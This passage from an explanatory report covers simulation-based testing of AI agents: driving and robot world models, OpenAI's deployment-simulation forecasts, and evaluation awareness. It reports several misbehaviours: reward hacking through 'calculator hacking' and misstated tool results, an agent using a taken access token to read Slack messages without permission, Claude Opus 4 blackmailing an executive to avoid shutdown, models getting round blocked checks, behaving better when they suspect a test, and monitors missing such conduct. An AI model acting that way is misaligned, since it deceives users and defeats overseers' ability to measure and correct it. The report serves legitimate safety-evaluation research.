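The simulators described so far mostly use equations and hand-built scenes. A world model is a simulator that learns from data to predict or generate what follows from an action. In February 2026, Waymo announced one for driving. Waymo adapted Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, to produce both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can control the simulated car's actions, rearrange the road and traffic, or describe a change, such as snow or nightfall, in words.

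The Waymo World Model can generate events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, including a tornado and an elephant in the road. It can also show what might have happened if a car had taken another route. A simulator that reconstructs a scene from recordings starts to produce visibly flawed images when the new route strays too far from the recorded one, because the cameras never captured those views. A world model fills in the missing views with plausible images. But plausible images don't show that the events would unfold that way, and Waymo's announcement gives no accuracy figures.

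*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) explains why a world model is least reliable for actions that are rare in its training data. Most driving data come from human drivers, who seldom swerve across a motorway for no reason or pull out in front of a fast car, so the data contain few examples of what follows. If an agent does either in a test, the world model has to extrapolate. The paper calls this the action-coverage gap. Testing an unusual agent in the air traffic twin raises the same problem, because the twin's accuracy was measured on flights directed by people.

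The gap is a particular problem for safety testing because the most concerning actions are often ones that careful drivers avoid. The data can also mislead about common actions. Drivers usually enter a junction when they have judged it safe, so a model could learn that entering a junction is normally followed by a safe crossing. It might then generate traffic that makes room for an agent that enters without looking.

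Errors also grow with time, because a world model uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) compared learned traffic models with SUMO, which moves vehicles by hand-written rules. Over eight seconds, the best learned model scored 0.75 for realism on a scale from 0 to 1, and SUMO scored 0.65. Over 60 seconds, that model's off-road rate was 2.1%, while SUMO's was 0.7%. A second learned model had an off-road rate of 15% and a collision rate of 25%. An agent tested in that traffic could fail because the simulated cars drove into it.

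### The admissibility ladder

For an ordinary simulator, engineers can check the equations for braking or the lidar separately. A world model has no such parts to inspect, so Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, L0 to L4. A model has to satisfy each level before it can claim the next:

| Level | What developers must show | What a test result then supports |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The generated world looks realistic and stays coherent | No claim about the agent |
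| L1: action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different events | The world responds to the agent, though perhaps not realistically |
| L2: envelope-declared | Reactions match reality within stated conditions and for a stated time, and the simulator detects and refuses other cases | Claims within those conditions |
| L3: failure-attributable | Testers can tell the simulator's failures from the agent's | The same claims, with failures outside the conditions now visible |
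| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Good results in simulation predict good results in reality within the stated conditions | Evidence for a safety argument |

Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on two open driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They gave each model 400 driving clips with a commanded manoeuvre, such as a left curve, and used a separate program to identify the manoeuvre in the generated video.

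| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video, standard measure (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Distance from real video, measure more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time before the average error exceeded half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

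Vista produced more realistic video, but Epona followed commands better, so a developer who chose a simulator by its images would have picked the one that more often showed the wrong manoeuvre. However, Epona scored slightly better on a third L0 measure, which compares cars' paths rather than images.

Comparing one pair of models can show that the two qualities may diverge, but not how often. The comparison was also uneven, because Oefinger and colleagues generated Epona's videos themselves but used published ones for Vista. The program that recovered the paths was off by 0.77 metres on real video, too little to explain the difference between the models.

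Neither model got beyond part of L2. The researchers measured how long each one followed its commands, but did not compare its reactions with real physics or test whether it could refuse unfamiliar situations. Even Epona's 3.2 seconds is shorter than the six seconds that the driving planners in the crash-scenario tests described earlier planned ahead. The ladder is also a proposal, and Oefinger and colleagues say nobody has established whether its levels are sufficient or in the right order.

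### World models for robots

Robotics has more of the evidence that L4 requires, because a robot arm can repeat a task on a table hundreds of times at little risk. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team adapted the video model Veo to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show after each movement. The team tested eight versions of a robot policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, such as putting grapes in a box, and people judged whether each eight-second episode succeeded. To compare the simulator with real robots, the team used more than 1,600 real-world trials, including tests with altered scenes.

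The world model ranked the eight policies accurately, although it predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved. It also predicted which changes would lower success the most. For the best policy, these were unfamiliar objects, followed by new backgrounds, while extra toys on the table mattered least. Across these changes, the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The team also used the model to look for dangerous behaviour in edited scenes, and reproduced some of it on real robots.

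Later papers report even higher correlations. *RoboWorld* (2026) compared simulated results for eight policies with a public leaderboard based on real robots and found a correlation of 0.989, using about 100 hours of computing on one advanced chip. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each tested in 90 matched sessions. This second test was less demanding because the world model received a fixed sequence of actions, so the policy could not react to the generated images. A language model judged the videos in both studies.

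The choice of world model makes a large difference. *BWM* (2026) lists six whose correlations on the same benchmark range from 0.48 to 0.99, though these models were compared with a conventional simulator rather than a real robot.

A high correlation between simulated and real success rates is enough for choosing between policies, but not for estimating how often a policy will fail. Suppose three policies succeed in 50%, 60% and 70% of real attempts, and a world model predicts 70%, 80% and 90%. The correlation is 1, but the best policy fails three times as often as predicted. Overestimates like this are common. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both world models it tested made tasks easier than they really were, and *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports slightly higher scores in simulation. *PlayWorld* (2026), which measured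 a correlation of 0.88, describes one cause as hallucinated success, in which the generated video shows a robot completing a task it would have failed.

L4, as Oefinger and colleagues define it, requires a measured correlation, so a simulator that is consistently too lenient could satisfy it. For a safety argument, developers should also report the difference between predicted and real failure rates, and how often simulated and real verdicts differ on individual tests.

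### When the agent and its simulator share a model

Errors are harder to find when the agent and its simulator come from the same source. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a Driver, a Simulator that tests it, and a Critic that judges how well it drove. Waymo adapts one large foundation model to each job, then trains smaller, faster models to imitate the large ones. One practical advantage is that an improvement to the foundation model can benefit all three systems.

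A mistake in the foundation model can also affect all three. If it represents people on mobility scooters badly, the Driver may misjudge them, the Simulator may generate few realistic ones, and the Critic may not flag the Driver's errors in passing them. Suppose the Driver misjudges one unusual road user in 100, and the Critic also overlooks one in 100. Both would be wrong once in 10,000 cases if their errors were independent, but once in 200 if the Critic overlooked half of the cases that the Driver got wrong. Waymo gives no figures for how often its systems make the same mistake.

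Training can strengthen the effect, as in the air traffic twin. Waymo trains the Driver in the Simulator with reinforcement learning, using feedback from the Critic, so the Driver can learn to exploit an error in either the Simulator or the Critic.

Separate checks help to the extent that they do not depend on the shared model. Waymo's cars have a validation layer that checks each planned path before the car follows it. Waymo says the foundation model's explicit descriptions of objects and roads make this possible. A check based on those descriptions could stop the car from hitting a pedestrian it had detected, but would need another source of information to protect a pedestrian the car had missed.

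A second simulator built by different methods would also help here, as a different aircraft model would for the air traffic twin. But two simulators may leave out the same thing, and Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that agreement between them does not show that they match physical results.

Real driving is the most independent check, because a collision happens whether or not any model predicted it. Waymo uses its cars' records to find poor driving and improve the Driver, but the Critic chooses which events to flag, so this process can miss the mistakes that the Critic misses. To estimate how often that happens, developers could have people review a random sample of drives that the Critic had passed. If the reviewers found no serious mistakes in 1,000 of these drives, developers could be 95% confident that the Critic overlooks such mistakes in at most about 0.3% of the drives it passes.

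## Can a language model's deployment be simulated before release?

The many conversations users have had with a language model show what people are likely to ask the next one. In deployment simulation, the developer runs an unreleased model on contexts sampled from those conversations and counts the bad replies. Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and compare its forecasts with what the models did after release.

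### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
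4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the method for detecting each, and measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same detection methods to real conversations with GPT-5.4. Check whether the audit missed anything important, whether each rate rose or fell as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were.

Because the requests are real, testers don't have to think of the situations in which a model might misbehave, and the model has fewer signs that it is being tested.

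In an ordinary chat, this is not a closed-loop test, because the run ends after the new model writes one reply and nobody sees how the user would have responded. The earlier replies also come from the old model, and the new one might never have written them. The method is like replaying a recorded drive and judging one decision at the end. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not noticeably improve their estimates. A single reply may therefore be enough for the kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, though not necessarily for harm that builds up over a long conversation.

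### How they tested it

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They studied only the "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer.

They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished work that the model did not do. The test oracle was another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, which was given written instructions for each category. It judged only the last reply in each conversation, and for the dishonesty categories it could also read the chain of thought.

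The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when people were already using the model. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so they could not have adjusted the new forecasts to fit them. The team scored these April forecasts in its main analysis, although strictly speaking they were not made before release.

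### How good were the forecasts?

OpenAI already tests new models on Challenging Prompts, which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. If a new model fails on more of them than the previous model did, misbehaviour may rise after release. Nine categories have such a test, giving 27 cases across three model changes. In 13 of these cases, the real rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). The two methods gave different predictions in five cases, and the simulation was right in all five.

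There are only 13 cases, though, and only four of them come from the blinded forecasts for GPT-5.4. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were in one category, extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts. The scores therefore tied each time, and the researchers counted a tie as a miss. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of the 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16. Press coverage such as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeated the 92% but left out the small number of cases behind it.

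The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. The largest errors were about ten times bigger.

A forecast can be quite accurate and still add nothing, because someone who simply assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one might do equally well. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this assumption in 11 of 20 categories. The table gives some of its best and worst results, as rates per 100,000 replies:

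| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Stating facts it had reasoned were untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Williams and colleagues had chosen a scoring rule in advance. If a behaviour occurs *K* times in *N* replies, a forecast of *p* scores:

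−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

Lower scores are better, and a forecast scores badly if it made the real count very unlikely. Averaged over the 20 categories, the simulation scored slightly worse than the assumption of no change, so the study does not support the claim that the simulation forecasts better overall (*p* = 0.66). The simulation did better on tool results and worse on untrue facts by almost the same amount, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

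The researchers point out that the simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is wrong by at least that much in all 11. The simulation was more accurate in only three of the other nine categories, and a developer can't tell before release which group a category will fall into. But a forecast of no change can never reveal an increase, whereas the simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. For a release decision, that warning probably matters more than a slightly worse average score.

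The simulation did better against rates estimated from the Challenging Prompts, beating them in six of nine categories. This baseline is weaker because the researchers had to estimate each rate from a line fitted to only three earlier models. They also corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the difference (*p* = 0.047) as confirmed. The forecasts they registered before the release had not clearly beaten this baseline either (*p* = 0.13).

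### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser tool to do arithmetic, then behaved as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking. It is a kind of reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that scores well in training but isn't what the developers wanted. Calculator hacking was more common in GPT-5.1 than any other misaligned behaviour that OpenAI measured in these releases. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misaligned behaviour in the ChatGPT conversations they studied.

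OpenAI was not tracking calculator hacking when it released GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran GPT-5.1 on old conversations with GPT-5 and found that the automated audit would have flagged the behaviour. GPT-5 had not behaved this way, but the users' ordinary requests were enough to elicit it from GPT-5.1. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, found in hindsight, of a fairly common behaviour, and Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

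They were much less successful at predicting how common the behaviour would be in GPT-5.4. The forecast was 1.7 in 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The rate in GPT-5.2 had been 11 in 100,000, so the forecast implied a large fall when the rate in fact more than tripled. An audit can discover a behaviour from a few examples, but it can estimate the rate accurately only if the simulation triggers the behaviour as often as real use does.

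OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, found no calculator hacking. OpenAI had changed its simulation by then, but the result is reassuring only if the new version can reproduce calculator hacking in a model known to do it. Running GPT-5.4 through the new version would be an easy way to check.

### Was it the simulator or the users?

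A forecast can fail because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people send different messages to the new model. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then ran it again on its own real conversations. The forecast error then splits into two factors:

forecast ÷ real rate = (*A* ÷ *B*) × (*B* ÷ real rate)

Here *A* is the forecast, which is the simulated rate for GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations, and *B* is the simulated rate for GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. *A* ÷ *B* measures the effect of the change in conversations, because the model and the simulator stay the same. *B* ÷ real rate measures the simulator's error, because the model and its users stay the same. If one factor is 2 and the other is ½, they cancel and the forecast matches the real rate by chance.

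The simulator caused most of the error in the worst forecasts. If it had reproduced the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was in their software for generating replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed it. This is good news for the method because developers can fix a simulator, though they can't control what users will ask.

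The choice of conversations to sample also affects the forecasts. For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. Updates to the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain some of this variation. The researchers sampled from a long period to get a broad mix of requests, but now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

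### Simulating an agent's tools

A coding agent may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times before it replies to the user, so it needs a closed-loop test. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict, and rebuilding the exact state of all those systems is often impractical.

OpenAI's answer is to have another language model play the tools, as in ToolEmu. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulating model four aids:

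- The record of the original run lets it return the same result for the same call. It can also reproduce failures such as a brief outage, which matters because unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave.
- A copy of the codebase as it stood at the time, in a sealed container, lets it run many commands for real.
- A database of tool calls and results from other conversations shows what a given tool's output normally looks like.
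- Read-only access to network services lets it look up what a request would probably have returned.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 tested the simulator's realism. It saw the start of a conversation and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid also helped on its own.

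A judge may do no better than guessing because it is a poor judge, even if the simulation is unrealistic. The researchers tried to guard against this by alternating between improving the judge's instructions and improving the simulator's. Two later system cards used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the judge. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 42% of the time in tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% of the time in tests of GPT-6 Astra. The newer judge may be better at telling the runs apart, or the simulation may be less realistic for newer models.

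A more direct check compares how often the agent misbehaves in simulation and in real use. OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 in simulation on tasks the model had already done and found that the rates agreed with the real ones just about within the margin of error. This test favors the simulator because the model tends to repeat what it did before, so the original record covers most of its calls. When a new model takes a different route, the record covers fewer of its calls, which resembles the action-coverage gap in driving world models.

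### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company's published report on the model's safety tests, included simulation-based estimates in April, with a warning that some had significant biases. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those estimates with GPT-5.5's real rates. It therefore never completed the fifth step for that model, and said it would prioritize this step for future system cards. Such problems are likely to recur while the method is improving quickly, but a forecast loses much of its advantage over an ordinary safety test if nobody can check it.

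For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI simulated both the new model and GPT-5.5 on the same kind of conversations and compared the results, so that errors common to both simulations would largely cancel out. OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that disallowed mental health replies would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It also expected about 30% fewer false claims of completed work. Some of these changes may be noise, because the statistical test OpenAI used would flag up to one in ten unchanged categories, and OpenAI did not correct for testing many categories at once.

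The same card includes a forecast for coding agents that OpenAI could compare with real use. In simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took more actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without approval, than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees using the new model. This agreement is some evidence that simulation can predict real use, but the simulated tasks included some that employees had given to an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast drew partly on use of the new model.

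In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. A language model that monitors for misbehaviour flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's as serious. Astra had more flags than Sol in one category, searching for credentials. In one of Astra's 34 serious runs, a user had asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Without asking for permission, Astra took an access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

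### What the monitor can miss

A comparison like 34 against 73 depends on the monitor's accuracy. OpenAI had an earlier version of the monitor judge 21 real runs ten times each. People had labelled all 21 as serious, and the monitor rated them as serious 97.6% of the time. It gave 63 borderline runs the same rating 69% of the time. To imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, the testers then removed one category at a time from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still detected a problem in almost all of the serious runs, but rated fewer than half of them as serious. OpenAI's staff mainly reviewed runs with serious ratings at the time, so they could easily have overlooked a new problem. This matters for the third step of the method, which is meant to find misbehaviour that nobody has described yet.

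The monitor also relies on the chain of thought to tell deliberate deception from an honest mistake. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models, so some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to see. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because Astra also did better in tests based on actions. For example, after a safety check blocked a command, Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none.

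### When the past is a poor guide

A forecast applies only to the kinds of use that were sampled to make it. For their ChatGPT forecasts, Williams and colleagues left out business customers, developers using the API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Misbehaviour may be more or less common in those conversations.

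People also use a better model differently. They may give it longer tasks or connect it to a bank account they would not have trusted to its predecessor, and old conversations don't include those situations. The four GPT-5 models were fairly similar, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work as well after a sudden change in what a model can do. After incidents led OpenAI to pause internal use of a model built for very long tasks, the company concluded that tests should match the length of real tasks as well as their content.

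OpenAI says the method also cannot be expected to measure failures that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and continues to use adversarial tests for those risks.

### Can outsiders run the test?

Outsiders can read OpenAI's forecasts, but they cannot repeat the simulation or count the real failures, because only OpenAI has the conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators had offered users free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the transcripts.

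In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of old public chats. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Using the WildChat forecasts to pick the better of two models gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared in the WildChat runs at about the rate seen in real use, so an outside auditor could have discovered it with only old public chats.

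The public data were much less useful for behaviour linked to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background, where the errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. Around two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting, so they give a model few chances to misuse a tool. Outsiders also usually can't see the chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader made the forecasts only a little worse on average but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, where grading depends on what the model believed.

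Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They gave each model 10,000 of the conversations and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to check the replies for misalignment. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long, high-stakes scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

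This agreement is surprising because the two tests are so different. A model's behaviour in everyday chats may predict how it would act when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as making things up or agreeing to too much, in which case we can learn little from the agreement about rare and dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also worry that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Switching the judge to o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

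## Does an agent behave differently inside a test?

An agent's behaviour in a simulated test can depend on the simulator. An agent trained in a simulator may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors, and a language model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently.

### Agents that learn the simulator's mistakes

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play a video game in which monsters throw fireballs and the player dodges left or right. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The agent trained entirely inside a world model built from recordings of the game.

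The agent found ways of moving that kept the world model's monsters from firing, and could even make a fireball disappear as it formed. None of this worked in the actual game. Ha and Schmidhuber then varied how randomly the world model chose among the outcomes it considered possible, and trained a new agent at each setting:

| Randomness setting | Average score in the world model | Average score in the actual game |
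|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moved at random scored 210 in the actual game, slightly more than the agent with the nearly perfect simulated score. More runs in the same world model would not have exposed the problem, because the monsters would have failed to fire in those runs too. Adding randomness to the world model helped because a trick that relies on one exact response stops working when the response varies, but too much randomness made the task harder to learn.

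Developers can apply the same idea to physics. For *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to requested positions, and varied the friction, weights, sizes, delays and sensor noise from run to run. Over ten trials on the physical hand, the trained policy achieved a median of 13 successful turns in a row, though individual trials ranged from one to 50. A policy trained without any of these variations had a median of zero, and one trained with all of them except the varied physics had a median of two. Training with all the variations took about 100 years of simulated practice, compared with about three without them. Randomisation protects only against errors in the properties that developers think to vary.

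A second simulator, used only for testing, can catch tricks that depend on the first one's code. In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues ran the same lane-keeping tests in two driving simulators built with different technology. Combining the results predicted failures better than using either simulator alone. But those failures occurred in a digital twin of a small physical car, so the evidence about real roads is indirect.

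Held-out scenarios, which developers keep out of training, help detect a different weakness: memorising the training scenarios. Cobbe and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a platform game that generates its own levels. Even after training on 16,000 levels, agents did worse on new ones, which shows how much they can memorise. However, new levels run on the same physics as the old ones, so in the fireball game, the monsters would have failed to fire in a held-out scenario as well.

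### How easily can a model recognise a test?

A language model can notice a simulator even if it never trained in one. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is in a test. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 as part of their work on deployment simulation.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares GPT-5.2's behaviour in real ChatGPT conversations, in simulated deployment and in traditional tests. The traditional tests included alignment tests, which give a model an opportunity to scheme or cheat, as well as coding tasks and a mathematics competition. The researchers used three measures:

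- For detection, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read the complete run and had to say whether it came from real use or from a test.
- For stated awareness, a monitor read the model's chain of thought and looked for explicit reasoning that it was in an alignment test.
- For metagaming, another monitor looked for reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the run. A model can reason this way without deciding whether it is in a test.

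| Measure | Real conversations | Alignment tests | Other traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% | 98.9–100% |
| Stated awareness | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% | None found |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 62–76% | 0.84% or more |

In simulated deployment, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. The detector therefore labelled at most about 14% of the simulated runs as tests.

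The detector relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real conversations were understandable, since many of those it mistook for tests involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Recognizing a test probably does little harm when the task is a mathematics problem, because the right answer is the same either way. It matters much more when the test is meant to show whether a model will be honest when it has a reason to lie.

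The simulated runs had an advantage in this comparison because GPT-5.2 continued its own past conversations. A new model has to continue from its predecessor's replies and might notice the change of style. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is somewhat reassuring on this point. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2's conversations to predict that GPT-5.4 would state that it was in a test in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 2.2.

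### Noticing, saying and acting

The near-100% detection figure may overstate how often a model notices a test while working on a task. The detector was given the whole run and a direct question, whereas a model in the middle of a task may never consider whether the task is real. Even in the alignment tests, GPT-5.2 stated its awareness in at most about a quarter of runs. A model can also notice a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behavior.

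Newer models raise the possibility that they are being tested much more often. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may have considered the possibility without believing it, and the figure does not measure how often the thought changed what the model did. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model voiced suspicion of tests more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

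OpenAI also found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Ordinary training may be part of the cause. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed o3 through a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities. The share of alignment-test runs in which o3 said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage contained no alignment tests. They suspect that thinking about how a task is graded helps the model get a high reward. Metagaming also rose in a test where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

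Later training can make the evidence harder to interpret. In a test that gives the model a reason to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs between the end of that training stage and o3's release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about grading.

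A model may be aware of a test without saying so, so Anthropic also examines its models' internal activity. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator reads the activity with interpretability tools, and a judge then scores each run from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of the test to a definite choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of audit runs, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

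This comes closer to measuring action than the other figures, but it still depends on a judge's interpretation. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate the direction or size of the effect. The safety results would hardly change if awareness made the model a little more polite in 43% of runs, but they could be badly wrong if it stopped the model from deceiving someone in even a few of those runs.

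### Does believing it is a test change what a model does?

For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put models in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 read emails showing that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers asked it to consider whether the situation was real or a test before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test.

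If that difference came entirely from the belief, it could distort a test result severely. Let *r* be the share of runs in which the model believes it is in a test, *f*₁ its failure rate in those runs and *f*₀ its failure rate in the others. Then:

overall failure rate = *r* × *f*₁ + (1 − *r*) × *f*₀

If a model with these two failure rates believed it was in a test in 90% of tests and 5% of matching real situations, it would fail in about 11% of the tests and 53% of the real situations.

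But the experiment did not show that the belief caused the difference in behaviour, because the researchers did not control which runs had it. Cautious reasoning might have made the model more likely both to suspect a test and to behave well. The model may also have said the situation was real because it had already begun to treat it as an emergency.

Experiments that change a model's belief about whether it is being tested give better evidence. In 2025, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against scheming before they act. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, fell from 13% to 0.4% of runs for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI warned that better recognition of tests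 might account for some of the fall, so the researchers altered the models' reasoning to make them more or less inclined to see the situation as a test. The models took fewer covert actions when they were more aware of being tested and more when they were less aware. The belief therefore did affect behaviour, though this doesn't settle how much of the thirtyfold fall it explains.

Anthropic found patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity linked to recognising a situation as artificial, and suppressed them while the model ran. In some cases the model then misbehaved more. Suppressing these patterns may also disturb other parts of the model's reasoning, which could explain some of the increase.

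Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, checked this kind of intervention on a model whose real behaviour they knew in advance. They had trained it to add type hints, a kind of label in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. When they suppressed its awareness of being tested, it wrote code as it would in real use, even when there was an obvious sign of a test. This is good evidence that the technique can work, but the habit was harmless and deliberately trained, and a tendency that a model acquired by itself may be harder to uncover.

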